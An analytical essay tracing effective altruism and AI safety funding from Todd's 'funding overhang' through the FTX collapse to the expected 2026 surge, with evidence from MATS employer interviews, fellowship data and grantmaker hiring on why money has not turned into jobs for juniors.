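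Todd concluded that the movement most needed people who could think of large projects, run them or judge grants. He would usually have preferred one more good person in such a role to a new donor giving $3m a year, and often to one giving $10m. For research assistants, operations staff and others in supporting roles, he put the equivalent donation at $400,000 to $4m a year. He repeated his advice to look at other options before earning to give, and asked people already doing it to consider whether they could switch.

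One reader asked why employers didn't simply pay more if a research assistant was worth that much. Todd guessed that doubling salaries would enlarge the pool of candidates by only about 10 per cent. Ten staff who cost $100,000 each and produce $1m of value each would create a surplus of $9m. If the employer doubled everyone's pay and gained an eleventh person, the surplus would fall to $8.8m. If a 20 per cent rise were enough to attract that person, the surplus would grow to about $9.7m, but Todd doubted that it would be enough. Another reader did not believe that members cared so little about pay, because if they did, most of the software engineers and consultants among them would be giving away over half their income, and far fewer did. Todd agreed that pay mattered to them somewhat.

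He also counted about 240 suitable openings a year on the 80,000 Hours job board, mostly in supporting roles, and guessed that about 1,000 members were at the stage of looking for such jobs.

One commenter feared that news of abundant money would mislead people, as talk of talent gaps had. Todd agreed that earlier messages had lacked nuance, but he was more worried that people were not ambitious enough. Most organisations in the movement could use no more than tens of millions of dollars a year, and he wanted projects that could use over $100m.

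Todd forecast that the overhang would last at least another five years, and he expected it to remain large for ten. He acknowledged that FTX could easily lose 80 per cent of its value in a crash or to a competitor, and that technology shares and cryptocurrencies seemed fairly likely to fall in the short term. But he also thought it more likely than not that another donor worth $20bn would appear, citing users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who gave a 50 per cent chance of a new donor on the scale of Moskovitz within five years. A reader pointed out that some of those forecasters probably had Bankman-Fried in mind, in which case Todd had counted him twice.

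### The Future Fund

Bankman-Fried made these donations mainly through the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 and announced that it might distribute up to $1bn that year. The fund's website eventually listed $160m in commitments, according to Inside Philanthropy's *The Philanthropic Fallout from the Collapse of FTX and Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022). Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022), published a few days later, put the fund's donations at over $190m. Observers had expected the fund to supply up to 40 per cent of the movement's grants for the long-term future in 2022. It paid for work on biological weapons, shelters and recovery after a catastrophe, as well as AI.

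The fund gave about $32m to AI safety between February and August. Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant called Elicit, received $5m, and a mathematician at Cornell received $1.5m for theoretical work on making AI systems behave as intended. Smaller grants went to a training programme for students ($490,000) and a survey of AI researchers ($250,000). But the fund seems to have accepted only about 4 per cent of applications, even though the movement had more money that year than ever before.

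In December 2022, the New York Times gave a larger figure for FTX's role in AI, counting over $530m in grants and investments to more than 70 AI-related recipients. Most of that was one purchase of a stake in a company, Anthropic, so the total is a poor measure of how much money was available to nonprofits or independent researchers.

In *EA and the current funding situation* (May 2022), the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism and an adviser to the fund, called the movement's position both an enormous responsibility and an incredible opportunity. He wrote that Bankman-Fried had an estimated $24bn and intended to give away essentially all of it, but that crypto assets were hard to value.

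Two months later, Todd wrote in *Let's stop saying funding overhang* (2022) that the surplus "seems to have gone away". Shares in Meta, the owner of Facebook, had fallen by more than half, and by the spring Open Philanthropy's assets were down by about 40 per cent. Yet in the same month as Todd's post, Ugarte repeated Todd's count with updated numbers in *Dissecting EA’s Balance Sheet* and still got $43bn. Donors could have that much money and still become more careful about what they funded.

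Todd now regretted the word "overhang", because it implies that there is a correct amount of money. He preferred to talk about a funding bar, meaning how good a project must be for a donor to fund it. Donors lower the bar when they have more money and raise it when they have less. This describes a downturn better than "overhang" does, because the best projects keep their grants when the bar rises, while those that only just cleared the old bar lose all their funding.

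### November 2022

In early November 2022, customers tried to withdraw billions of dollars from FTX, which could not pay them. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November. Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022) quotes their warning that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. By 13 November, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, thought it very likely that FTX had committed fraud (*Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, 2022).

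Some organisations had planned their year around grants that never arrived. Others had received their grants but could not safely spend them, because the people winding up a bankrupt company can reclaim some of the payments it made shortly before it failed and share the money among its creditors. Many recipients of grants made after 11 August had to return them.

Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy, the one remaining donor on that scale, would also pause most new commitments to work on the long-term future, probably for about a month, and then apply a higher bar. He still expected this work to grow. The fall in Meta's shares had reduced what Open Philanthropy could spend, and some of FTX's former grantees would also be asking it for help.

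Outsiders did not know exactly how much money was left. Inside Philanthropy reported that Moskovitz's wealth had fallen from $21bn to $12bn in a year. When *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* (2022) tried to estimate the movement's remaining money, Moskovitz replied that Bloomberg's figure for his fortune was about right, apart from roughly $3bn already in foundations, while Forbes's estimate was about half of Bloomberg's.

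The total comes to $22bn if we count $15bn for Moskovitz, nothing for FTX and the same $7bn that Todd had attributed to everyone else. That is less than half of what he had counted 16 months earlier, but his formula for the overhang would still give a surplus. Spending 2 per cent of $22bn provides $440m a year, and employing 30 per cent of 7,500 people costs $225m. The remaining $215m is more than the surplus in his example for 2015.

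Money per person, by contrast, was $4m in Todd's example for 2015, $6.7m in 2021 and about $2.9m after the collapse. This measure fits what applicants experienced much better. The formula treats all the committed money as available for the movement's own members. But Open Philanthropy expected to put about half its giving into global health and wellbeing, where donors can spend large sums without hiring many members of the movement. The formula also leaves out costs other than employing people.

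### Why the money could go so quickly

Most of the $46bn was the market value of shares and tokens held by a few people. Todd had warned that these owners could not have sold a large part of their stakes without driving the price down. In October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed, the New York Times asked Bankman-Fried whether he had set up an endowment. He replied, "I'm not liquid enough for it to make sense to do an endowment". The Future Fund was passing on money as it came in, so it had no reserve when FTX failed. Moskovitz and Tuna had also lost billions, but part of their money was already in foundations, and their holdings kept some value.

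The donors were also exposed to the same risks, because most of the committed money depended on Facebook and FTX. Todd estimated that FTX shares and the cryptocurrency Ethereum were about five times as volatile as Facebook shares. He advised smaller donors to hold assets that would not fall at the same time, and in 2022 technology shares and cryptocurrencies did fall together.

Todd's 2015 argument that donors soon fill funding gaps holds for gaps of a few million dollars. When one of the two largest donors disappears, only the other is big enough to replace it, and when FTX failed, the other donor had just become poorer.

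People could not adjust that quickly. Someone who read Todd's estimate in July 2021 and began a two-year master's degree that autumn would have graduated in the summer of 2023, into a field with one very large donor instead of two. Someone who had left a job in finance to start a nonprofit might have been able to return, but without the promotions they had missed. The surplus lasted about one more year, although Todd had forecast at least five, long enough to make such choices look safe.

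The fall in funding hurt people less if employers outside the movement wanted their skills. A machine learning engineer could apply to a company, but someone who had spent two years learning to run student retreats, or to study shelters for surviving a pandemic, had far fewer job options.

### Funding for AI safety to 2024

The setback for AI safety as a whole was shorter than the drop in committed money suggests. The available funding totals cover different funders and define the field differently, so they show only the general direction.

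| Year | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Estimated spending on AI safety | $9m |
| 2019 | Spending by effective altruist donors | $40m |
| 2022 | Grants from four main funds | $117m |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building | $168m |

The total for 2022 consists of about $73m from Open Philanthropy, $32m from the Future Fund up to August, $7m from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $5m from the Long-Term Future Fund. The Future Fund supplied more than a quarter of this in seven months, though some of its money may never have reached the grantees. By 2024 Open Philanthropy alone was committing more than all four gave in 2022, although its figure covers a wider range of work.

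Other sources did not depend on FTX. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $13m to AI safety in its first round of 2023, nearly twice its total for all of 2022. The US National Science Foundation set up a programme worth $10m a year for 2023 and 2024, with Open Philanthropy paying a quarter of the total. The safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture probably cost about $32m a year (plausible range $19m to $54m), an estimate based on guesses of each team's size and cost per employee.

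These totals are a poor guide to how easy it was to get a small grant. Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was $265,000, an amount suited to an organisation rather than to someone who wanted six months to retrain. People working alone could struggle to get funding even in a year when Open Philanthropy's larger grantees did well.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

People in that position often applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, which pools donations and gives them out. The fund began in 2017, when few others made grants for AI safety. The median grant was about $23,000, and typical recipients were individuals who wanted to learn a skill, change career or do independent research. An applicant's chances varied a good deal between rounds, with 19 per cent of proposals accepted in one 2021 round and 54 per cent in another.

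The fund had many small donors, and about half of its money in 2022 came directly from donors, but about 40 per cent came from Open Philanthropy. Applicants therefore could not treat it as a fully independent source of funding when Open Philanthropy raised its bar for grants.

In 2023, the fund and Open Philanthropy tried to become more independent of each other. The fund's chair, Asya Bergal, had joined Open Philanthropy's staff and planned to step down as chair in October so that she would no longer help run both. Open Philanthropy also offered to match up to $3.5m in donations to the fund, and EA Funds had used the full amount by 21 December. Small donors evidently still wanted to support this kind of grant, but the matching money came from the donor the fund was trying to depend on less.

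According to Manifund, the fund gave about $5m to $6m a year to AI safety until 2024, then only $1.2m in 2025. In August 2026 the fund's managers announced that they would close it.

*Closing the LTFF* (2026) explains that other funders now ran large programmes for the same kinds of work, and that the fund's managers, most of whom made grants part-time, had found more useful things to do. Lack of money was not among the main reasons the managers gave for closing the fund. The paper also describes legal difficulties with some of the grants they were most excited about, which went to individuals, to companies or to work close to politics. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time and created risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund, and over the years the managers had become more cautious about what they would consider. So a person with an unusual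 project could find it hard to get a grant even when the fund had money.

About $2.8m remained. The managers decided to distribute up to three quarters of it themselves, mainly through a new joint funding round called Lightcone Commons, and to give the rest to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. They did not hand over the old name because they thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people and that a new team should earn its own. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* takes a similar view. The organisation had evaluated the old fund in 2023 and relied on it for its recommendations, but does not yet recommend the new one.

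The successor will also take applications from individuals at any time. Its founders at EA Funds expect a great deal of philanthropic money to arrive soon and doubt that the field has enough organisations to use it, whereas the worry after FTX collapsed was a shortage of money.

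## AI safety research from 2024 to 2026, with many beginners and few supervisors

The number of people working on AI safety kept growing while donors were recovering from the loss of FTX. The usual figure of 1,100 comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. Its revised version lists 67 active technical organisations with 604 full-time equivalents, and 49 non-technical ones with 500. McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then guessed how many people at each worked on safety from its staff page, LinkedIn and publications. He estimated that technical staff had grown by 21 per cent a year since 2010 and non-technical staff by about 30 per cent.

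McAleese's estimate of the growth rate in technical AI safety researchers is probably too low. He assumed that each organisation had been its current size since it opened, so he counted 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010. A reader remembered at most 30 researchers in the whole field in 2015, and McAleese agreed that his own figure of about 50 was too high.

The current total is probably too low as well. Another reader noticed that McAleese's new count had more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while his 2022 count had fewer than 50 for the same year. The reader suspected that McAleese kept finding people he had previously missed, and that the true number today might therefore be 50 to 100 per cent higher. McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also changed how he filled in past years, so the reader's estimate may be too high. The count also had smaller errors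 in both directions. A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI counted 18 technical staff there instead of 10, and McAleese had entered the research group Apart twice.

A list of safety organisations also leaves out people who do safety research elsewhere. Three leading machine learning conferences accepted 101 papers on AI safety in 2023 and 744 in 2025, based on a language model's classification of titles and abstracts. Of 954 such papers from 2026, only 150 were linked to a known safety organisation or funder. Some of this work has little to do with catastrophic risk, but the researchers doing it could plausibly move closer to the field.

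No better count seems to exist. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, treats a 2023 estimate as the latest good one. Its list of things that somebody should publish includes a reliable figure for 2026.

### What employers told MATS

MATS, a training programme based mainly in Berkeley and London, pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. It has twice asked employers whom it should train. In early 2024, yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, managers, funders and policy experts for *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, published that May. MATS Research conducted 23 more interviews in late 2025, which also covered some policy work.

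The 2024 study sorted researchers into three types. Connectors think up new research directions and link theory to experiments. Iterators run experiments quickly, usually within a direction someone else has set. Amplifiers know enough to follow the research but are most useful for managing people and projects. Few people fit one type exactly, and the differences shrink with experience.

| Type | Demand in early 2024 | Demand in late 2025 |
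|---|---|---|
| Connectors | Low, except for people with a strong record | Most technical organisations expected it to rise within two years |
| Iterators | Highest at AI companies, small nonprofits and universities | Still high, though employers expected AI tools to take over much of the routine work |
| Amplifiers | Highest at organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Growing, especially in policy |

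Employers wanted few Connectors in 2024 because a small research organisation usually exists to pursue its founder's ideas. When the interviewer asked one manager whether another person with big ideas would help, the manager said that "the ideas would have to be really good". Yet many MATS applicants hoped to become Connectors, the type that employers wanted least and that takes longest to train, since it requires years of argument with people who already know the subject.

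A reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a real limit of the method, since someone who might start a useful new organisation would not appear in existing organisations' hiring plans. The reply was that MATS had deliberately said little about founders.

Yams and colleagues set out to test the common claim that research leadership was the field's main bottleneck, and found it only partly accurate. It applied mostly to medium-sized organisations, and even those often needed someone good with people more than someone with deep ideas. Organisations with fewer than ten staff generally had enough ideas but too little money.

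But managers were already in short supply. Many interviewees said they wanted something like 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. In the discussion that followed, yams estimated that each manager allows an organisation to take on five to ten Iterators. If the manager gets credit for about half of the team's output, and the organisation could not otherwise have hired the team, the manager is worth 2.5 to five employees. Someone from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, thought the study still understated the need for managers. That team considered them its most important hires.

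By late 2025 the lack of supervisors had become the main finding. MATS Research reported that many talented juniors were entering the field but that even organisations with money to hire could not absorb them, because each senior researcher can guide only a few people before the quality of the guidance falls.

It is hard to say how much changed between the two studies, because neither was quantitative and they asked different people. The 2024 interviewees also disagreed in their predictions about future needs. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, the person who replied said that MATS "didn't expressly assess" this, but had the impression that the three types still made sense, that demand was moving towards Connectors and that the earlier predictions had been roughly right. MATS also has an interest in the result, since it asks donors to pay for training under mentors.

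Even so, the finding is believable. According to Żurek, research by BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory AI safety courses, also pointed to a need for senior researchers. GiveWell had run into the same limit in charity research years earlier, which suggests that the difficulty comes from judgement-heavy work in small organisations and isn't specific to AI.

### Why an employer with money turns away able juniors

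Suppose a senior researcher can spare ten hours a week to supervise others. An able graduate would do work worth 60 units a year but needs five of those hours. A more experienced applicant, at the same salary, would do work worth only 50 units but needs one hour. An employer short of money should prefer the graduate, but one short of supervisors should compare the work done per weekly hour of supervision. The ten hours would support either two such graduates, producing 120 units a year, or ten of the more experienced people, producing 500.

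If the employer finds only three experienced people, it has seven hours of supervision left. That is enough for a graduate, but the employer may still refuse to hire one. If it expects five more experienced applicants in six months, hiring a graduate now would leave room for only two of them. The graduate would add 60 units over the year, but the three people turned away would have added 75 in the second half alone. The employer therefore rejects the graduate and leaves the post open and the money unspent. A larger budget would not change this decision unless it were used to hire another supervisor.

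These numbers are invented, but they fit what employers told MATS Research. Employers looked for people who could set their own direction and contribute immediately. They also feared making a poor hire, who would take up supervision that someone else could have used. They most trusted the judgment of a colleague who had worked with the candidate. Interviews, credentials and even publications counted for less, and ordinary academic references counted for almost nothing, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".

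This makes it hard to get in without already knowing someone. Training programmes help, because they give a mentor several months to watch a candidate work. Some employers worry about hiring the wrong person and want trials longer than three months, which they found too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others worry about missing good candidates and want four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them test four or five times as many people.

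Besides the shortage of supervisors, internal headcount rules stopped some large organisations from hiring, even though they had room for more people. AI companies also have safety jobs that no outside programme can prepare people for. These jobs involve building a safety measure into a commercial model without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and the companies fill them largely with their own engineers.

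AI tools were strengthening the preference for experience. Managers told MATS Research that senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and someone must later rewrite it. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years.

Hiring only people who need no training may make sense for each employer but be bad for the field. Today's juniors are the only large source of future supervisors, but an organisation that trains them bears the cost and may lose them to another employer. Suppose each supervisor trains three people over three years and one of the three becomes a supervisor. The number of supervisors then doubles every three years, or grows by 26 per cent a year. That growth stops if employers don't train anyone.

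Donor-funded programmes can bear some of this cost. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, said on Jacob Haimes's podcast *Into AI Safety* that MATS picks the people it can turn into research leaders fastest, even if others would improve more during the programme. Kidd hopes the people it picks will then supervise those MATS had no room for, and many former participants have become mentors in other programmes.

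Kidd called mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety. But he told Haimes that 275 people had applied to be mentors for one summer and that MATS had rejected about 80 per cent of them. He thought 100 to 150 of those rejected were good enough, and passed their names to other programmes. So people willing to guide a beginner for three months may not be so rare. Managing an employee for years is a larger commitment, and a rejected mentor may have no job to offer. Still, part of the shortage seems to be a lack of organisations and posts through which willing supervisors could take people on.

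### More trainees than jobs

Most beginners now try to enter the field through fellowships, short training programmes in which they do a project with a mentor. Żurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026. Kairos had given the same range in April 2026 for more than 20 research fellowships, which seem to include some policy research. The two estimates are probably not independent.

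At the growth rates in McAleese's count, the whole field would add about 280 jobs a year, or about 560 if it is twice as large as he estimated. People also leave and need replacing, but most of 2,000 fellows probably could not find work in the field in a single year.

MATS nonetheless reports that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety and that 10 per cent founded organisations. If 80 per cent of 2,000 fellows a year went into AI safety, 1,600 people would join a field of 1,100 each year. The most likely explanation is that some fellows are counted more than once. Kairos describes a typical route to a research job through four programmes in a row, and someone who completes two of them in a year counts twice. Fellows may also take research jobs that a list of safety organisations misses. Because MATS is better known than most programmes, Żurek doubted that fellowships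 in general place more than 80 per cent and saw several reasons why the share might be lower. Nobody has published a reliable figure for fellowships as a whole.

Fellowships are also difficult to get into. Żurek found that many accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, a lower rate than the most selective American universities. The finding came from her own research, which was unpublished when the review appeared, so readers could not check which programmes she had included. Acceptance rates are also a poor measure of how many people are turned away from the field for good, because one person may apply to ten programmes.

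Programmes this selective will reject many applicants who are as good as those they admit, or better. Żurek noted that even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well. Suppose the correlation between applicants' scores and their later performance is 0.5, and both follow a bell curve. A programme that takes the top 3 per cent by score will then admit only about a fifth of the applicants who would have performed in the top 3 per cent. Those it admits will perform at about the 87th percentile on average. The real correlation may be lower, because programmes have to read thousands of applications in a few weeks.

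Many fellowships nevertheless leave places unfilled, even though 97 per cent of applicants are turned away. They must be applying a fixed standard rather than filling every place from a ranked list, or individual mentors must be refusing candidates. Żurek proposed some simple remedies, such as telling rejected applicants if they had met the standard, or letting those who nearly got in go straight to the interview stage at another programme.

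### Generalists, policy, security and founders

Kairos counted about seven fellowships for people who do not want to be researchers, with around 300 places a year in total. These programmes have to cover what the field calls generalists, including programme managers, recruiters, communications staff and chiefs of staff.

Kairos thought generalists were now the biggest gap, partly because of its own hiring and that of organisations it knew. Their research posts each attracted dozens of qualified applicants. Their other posts drew hundreds of applications, but often five or fewer came from people who were competent, cared about the mission and knew enough about AI safety. This evidence comes from employers' own accounts, and Kairos was about to launch a programme for generalists, which may have influenced its view. It also put the number of researchers at a few thousand, several times McAleese's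 count, so it may have misjudged the balance between researchers and generalists.

Posts that require more knowledge of AI safety are harder to fill. An organisation can hire an accountant or a lawyer from anywhere, but someone who chooses fellowship participants or advises donors needs to know who is doing what and why. Żurek, who had spoken to five senior operations professionals, thought that heads of operations and chiefs of staff were especially scarce. Employers wanted both experience and commitment to the mission, but mostly found people with only one. An organisation without a head of operations may also be unable to hire more researchers.

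Some employers find hiring harder than others. Kidd told Haimes that MATS had hired only 2 to 3 per cent of recent applicants for operations jobs and seemed to have enough qualified ones, though he also thought that finding more Amplifiers was the easiest improvement the field could make. MATS is well known and can attract people whom a new organisation cannot. The head of one small research group said that it had solved its own difficulty by hiring someone through a personal recommendation, which doesn't help candidates without connections.

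Some of the shortage may come from where employers look rather than from a lack of people. Żurek wrote that almost no groups outside AI safety and effective altruism had experience of field-building, which means attracting people to a field, training them and finding them jobs. A reader found this astounding. The environmental movement, trade unions and public health campaigns have done such work for generations. Żurek had already told another reader that people with this experience exist but are hard to search for, because they share no professional network and their job titles rarely mention field-building.

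In policy work, Żurek found 15 to 20 fellowships and guessed that several hundred people finish them each year. At least a few of the fellowships had left places empty despite many applications. Unpublished data she had seen suggested a need for experienced political operators and for people with both technical knowledge and an understanding of policy. She was less sure about policy than about any other area she covered, and the most detailed public account of what employers wanted was three years old.

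The interviews by MATS Research help explain why technical researchers cannot easily switch to policy. Many strong candidates did not know which government agencies exist or how a legislature differs from the executive. Employers thought people learnt this mainly by working in government. But some of those jobs require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and many require living in Washington or Brussels. A staff shortage in Brussels may therefore not help a qualified person in California find a job. MATS Research held fewer policy interviews than technical ones, so these findings are less certain.

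The best data on demand is for information security. AI companies sought security skills in nearly half of their posts on the 80,000 Hours job board, according to Żurek, and very few programmes in the field train people in them. However, the advertisements do not show how long posts stay empty, and these companies can recruit from the whole cybersecurity industry. Żurek also wanted someone to forecast how demand would change after Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities.

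The evidence on whether founders are scarce is mostly opinion. Żurek guessed that people start a few dozen AI safety organisations a year at most and that only a handful achieve much. She knew of no incubator (a programme that helps people start organisations) that had reported a lack of promising founders. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving complained of too few promising applications for new projects. This is stronger evidence of a shortage, but it could also mean that good founders exist and do not know how to win a funder's trust.

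Kidd's account to Haimes supports that reading. Funders often rely on references from senior researchers. A researcher can publish a good paper and get a reference from a well-known supervisor, but a founder has no such standard route. Żurek added that founders take on more risk than researchers without gaining more pay or status. She suspected that leaders were scarce too, but an organisation that cannot find a director may promote a researcher who would rather do research, so the post looks filled from outside.

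### Hundreds of applicants for one post

Many job seekers in the field do not believe that it lacks talent. One applicant argued on the EA Forum that every job opening seemed to attract hundreds of people, many with elite credentials, so the field seemed to have all the staff it needed. The applicant said that if the problem was urgent and organisations had money, they should create more jobs, and compared them with technology companies during the Covid pandemic, which hired quickly and trained people who were not a perfect fit.

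The manager of the 80,000 Hours job board replied that applicants with excellent credentials often lack the specific skills and field knowledge a job requires, and that organisations may not have enough managers to take on more people.

The applicant still objected. An employer with 300 good candidates will naturally choose the one who needs the least help, the applicant argued, but it should not then tell the public that it is desperate for people. The applicant added that if managers are the bottleneck, organisations with spare money should spend it on managers and training. Another reader compared the field to a restaurant that advertises a dish all over the city, runs out after 50 customers, and cannot bring the rest back by telling them the dish is delicious.

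The employers have the better argument about the number of applicants. The 2018 hiring rounds had already shown that a post can attract many applicants even when few people can do the job. Applicant numbers are also partly inflated. Employers reported in 2026 that AI had made applications so easy to produce that some candidates could not discuss the experience on their own résumés. Others had impressive records but did badly when asked to do a sample of the work.

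But the applicant made a good point about managers, which employers have only partly addressed. According to yams, DeepMind has separated managing people from leading research, which makes each job easier to fill, and several growing organisations have done something similar. Żurek said that a good research manager doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher. If that is right, some of the missing supervisors may already be among the applicants. One hiring manager regularly found at least 20 applicants per round who seemed ready for the next stage.

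People with long careers elsewhere have had particular trouble getting through hiring processes. In 2026 one senior professional described eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. That was more than the candidate would have expected for a higher-level job in another industry. If one manager makes room for five to ten researchers, as yams estimated, an organisation that leaves the post empty for eight months loses three to seven researcher-years of work.

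## The call for grantmakers as funding grew in 2026

The main funders of AI safety expected to give roughly three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. The table uses the November edition of the funder bulletin from Manifund, a platform where donors choose which projects to fund.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Its own forecast |
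| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | A target it has since taken off its website |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | The most it plans to give |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | A plan in a job advert |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Mostly published grants |
| Lightcone Commons | not yet running | $45m | Its forecast for one round |
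| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Private communications |
| Five smaller funders | about $17m | $53m | Mostly estimates |

The rows add up to about $570m for 2025 and $1.85bn for 2026, but most of the 2026 figures are plans or guesses. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, also uses its $100m to fund animal welfare and other causes. Astralis, which pools money from donors in several countries, had raised a little over $60m by August. Manifund's own database lists $25m instead of $40m for the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which makes quick grants to fill urgent gaps.

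The table may also count some money twice. Moskovitz supplied $29m of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and planned to put about $5m into the first round of Lightcone Commons, and Coefficient Giving may include these sums in its own total. BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders, runs partly on a $25.6m grant from Coefficient. Manifund thinks such overlaps do not change the overall picture much, and the known ones are small next to $1.85bn.

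Coefficient Giving's $1bn matters far more, but its staff have given two accounts of what it covers. In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of its AI teams, expected about $1bn in AI grants from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. In the job advert for the same hiring round, Coefficient gave about $1bn as the total for AI and biosecurity together. In September it said it expected to exceed $1bn for AI work alone and had committed at least another $150m to biosecurity so far that year. Muehlhauser's larger estimate for AI therefore seems to have been right, although Manifund still describes the $1bn as money for catastrophic risks in general.

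The 2025 figure also depends on definitions. Manifund reached $409m by adding up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, while Coefficient's own total for technical safety, security and field-building was $351m. Outsiders cannot yet check most of the 2026 total. By mid-October the same two lists contained about $287m of grants for the year and omitted several of the largest known grants.

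Even Coefficient Giving did not foresee the increase. In March 2026 its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time setting up organisations that could use more money in 2027 and 2028. Coefficient then committed $352m in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

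### The money from Anthropic's stock market listing

Much larger sums may follow from Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, valuing the company at about $1.5tn, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. The pledge is worth $112bn at the listing price, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL.

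The value of this pledge changes with the share price. In March 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380bn, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the same pledge at $37.8bn. Its value roughly tripled in eight months without any founder promising a larger share, and it could fall just as quickly.

Anthropic and its employees could also give money. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports an estimate by the technology news site TechCrunch of $80bn in a fund owned by the company, $23bn in pledges from employees and $53bn that Anthropic would add to match the pledges. This total cannot include the founders' full $112bn, since employee pledges make up only $23bn of it. The estimate assumes a share price of about $95. At the listing price, the company's fund would hold about $71bn.

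Very little of this can reach charities immediately. Mint reports that employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results. After that, most must set the number, price and date of each sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days. The prospectus releases shares in stages. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists one release of up to 3 billion shares no later than 180 days after the prospectus, or about mid-May 2027. According to KSL, many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring.

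A pledge also goes through several stages before it pays anyone's salary. The donor has to hand over the shares, often to a donor-advised fund, an account from which the donor can recommend grants later. Somebody then has to choose a recipient, agree a grant and send the money. These stages can be far apart. For example, Manifund cites a September 2026 report that the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced commitments of $815m across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200m. By November the foundation had still not published a list of the AI grants it had been finalising in June.

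Much of the money will go to other causes. KSL found poverty and animal welfare charities preparing for donations. The first commitment from Anthropic's company fund was $200m to study how AI affects workers. The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* adds that the fund may pay communities harmed by automation but cannot support lobbying or political campaigns. That restriction would rule out some AI policy work.

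Coefficient has already responded to the expected wealth by giving more to global health. In July it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommended charities from $175m to $1bn. EA Funds noted that Coefficient justified this one-off increase partly by the growth it expected in future funding. So the prospect of AI wealth can lead funders to give large sums to causes other than AI safety.

Nobody has published a reliable forecast of AI safety's share, and plausible assumptions give very different answers. If the founders gave away 1 per cent of their $112bn each year, the rate at which Todd's donors gave in 2021, and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $112m a year. If they gave 5 per cent and half went to AI safety, it would receive $2.8bn a year, about one and a half times the 2026 total in the table.

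Some organisations may stay short of money even in the second case. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, wrote that groups campaigning to pause AI development were unlikely to receive much from people who own shares in an AI company. Independent reviewers face a different problem. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, wrote that its employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. But Anthropic's policy requires those reviewers to have no financial interest in the company.

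After the failure of FTX, charities are wary of relying on such promises. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, told Transformer that, unlike in the FTX case, nobody could reclaim donations that AI company employees had made from honestly earned shares, even if the companies lost most of their value. He also argued that if large donations are coming next year, a dollar given now is worth more. EA Funds makes a similar case for its new fund, arguing that an organisation needs a small first grant and time to grow before it can use a large one.

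### Muehlhauser's case for more grantmakers

Muehlhauser thought the field had too few people to direct the money it already had. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, he wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety over the next several years, but only a tiny number of advisers could find and check projects for them. A new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30m in the first year and might direct over $100m.

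He wrote that if Coefficient hired one fewer grantmaker, those millions would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient routinely ended hiring rounds with unfilled places, and when a strong candidate turned down an offer, the post often stayed empty rather than going to a slightly weaker candidate. It had extended the current round's deadline to 24 May because it had too few applications.

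The $30m is the amount of other people's money that a grantmaker directs, not the donation equivalent of their work. By Muehlhauser's account, most of that money would still be there a year later. If a one-year delay reduces the good the money does by a tenth, directing $30m now is worth about $3m. If advanced AI is so close that a delayed grant does only half as much good, it is worth $15m. Both are large sums for one employee's work, but the answer depends heavily on AI timelines.

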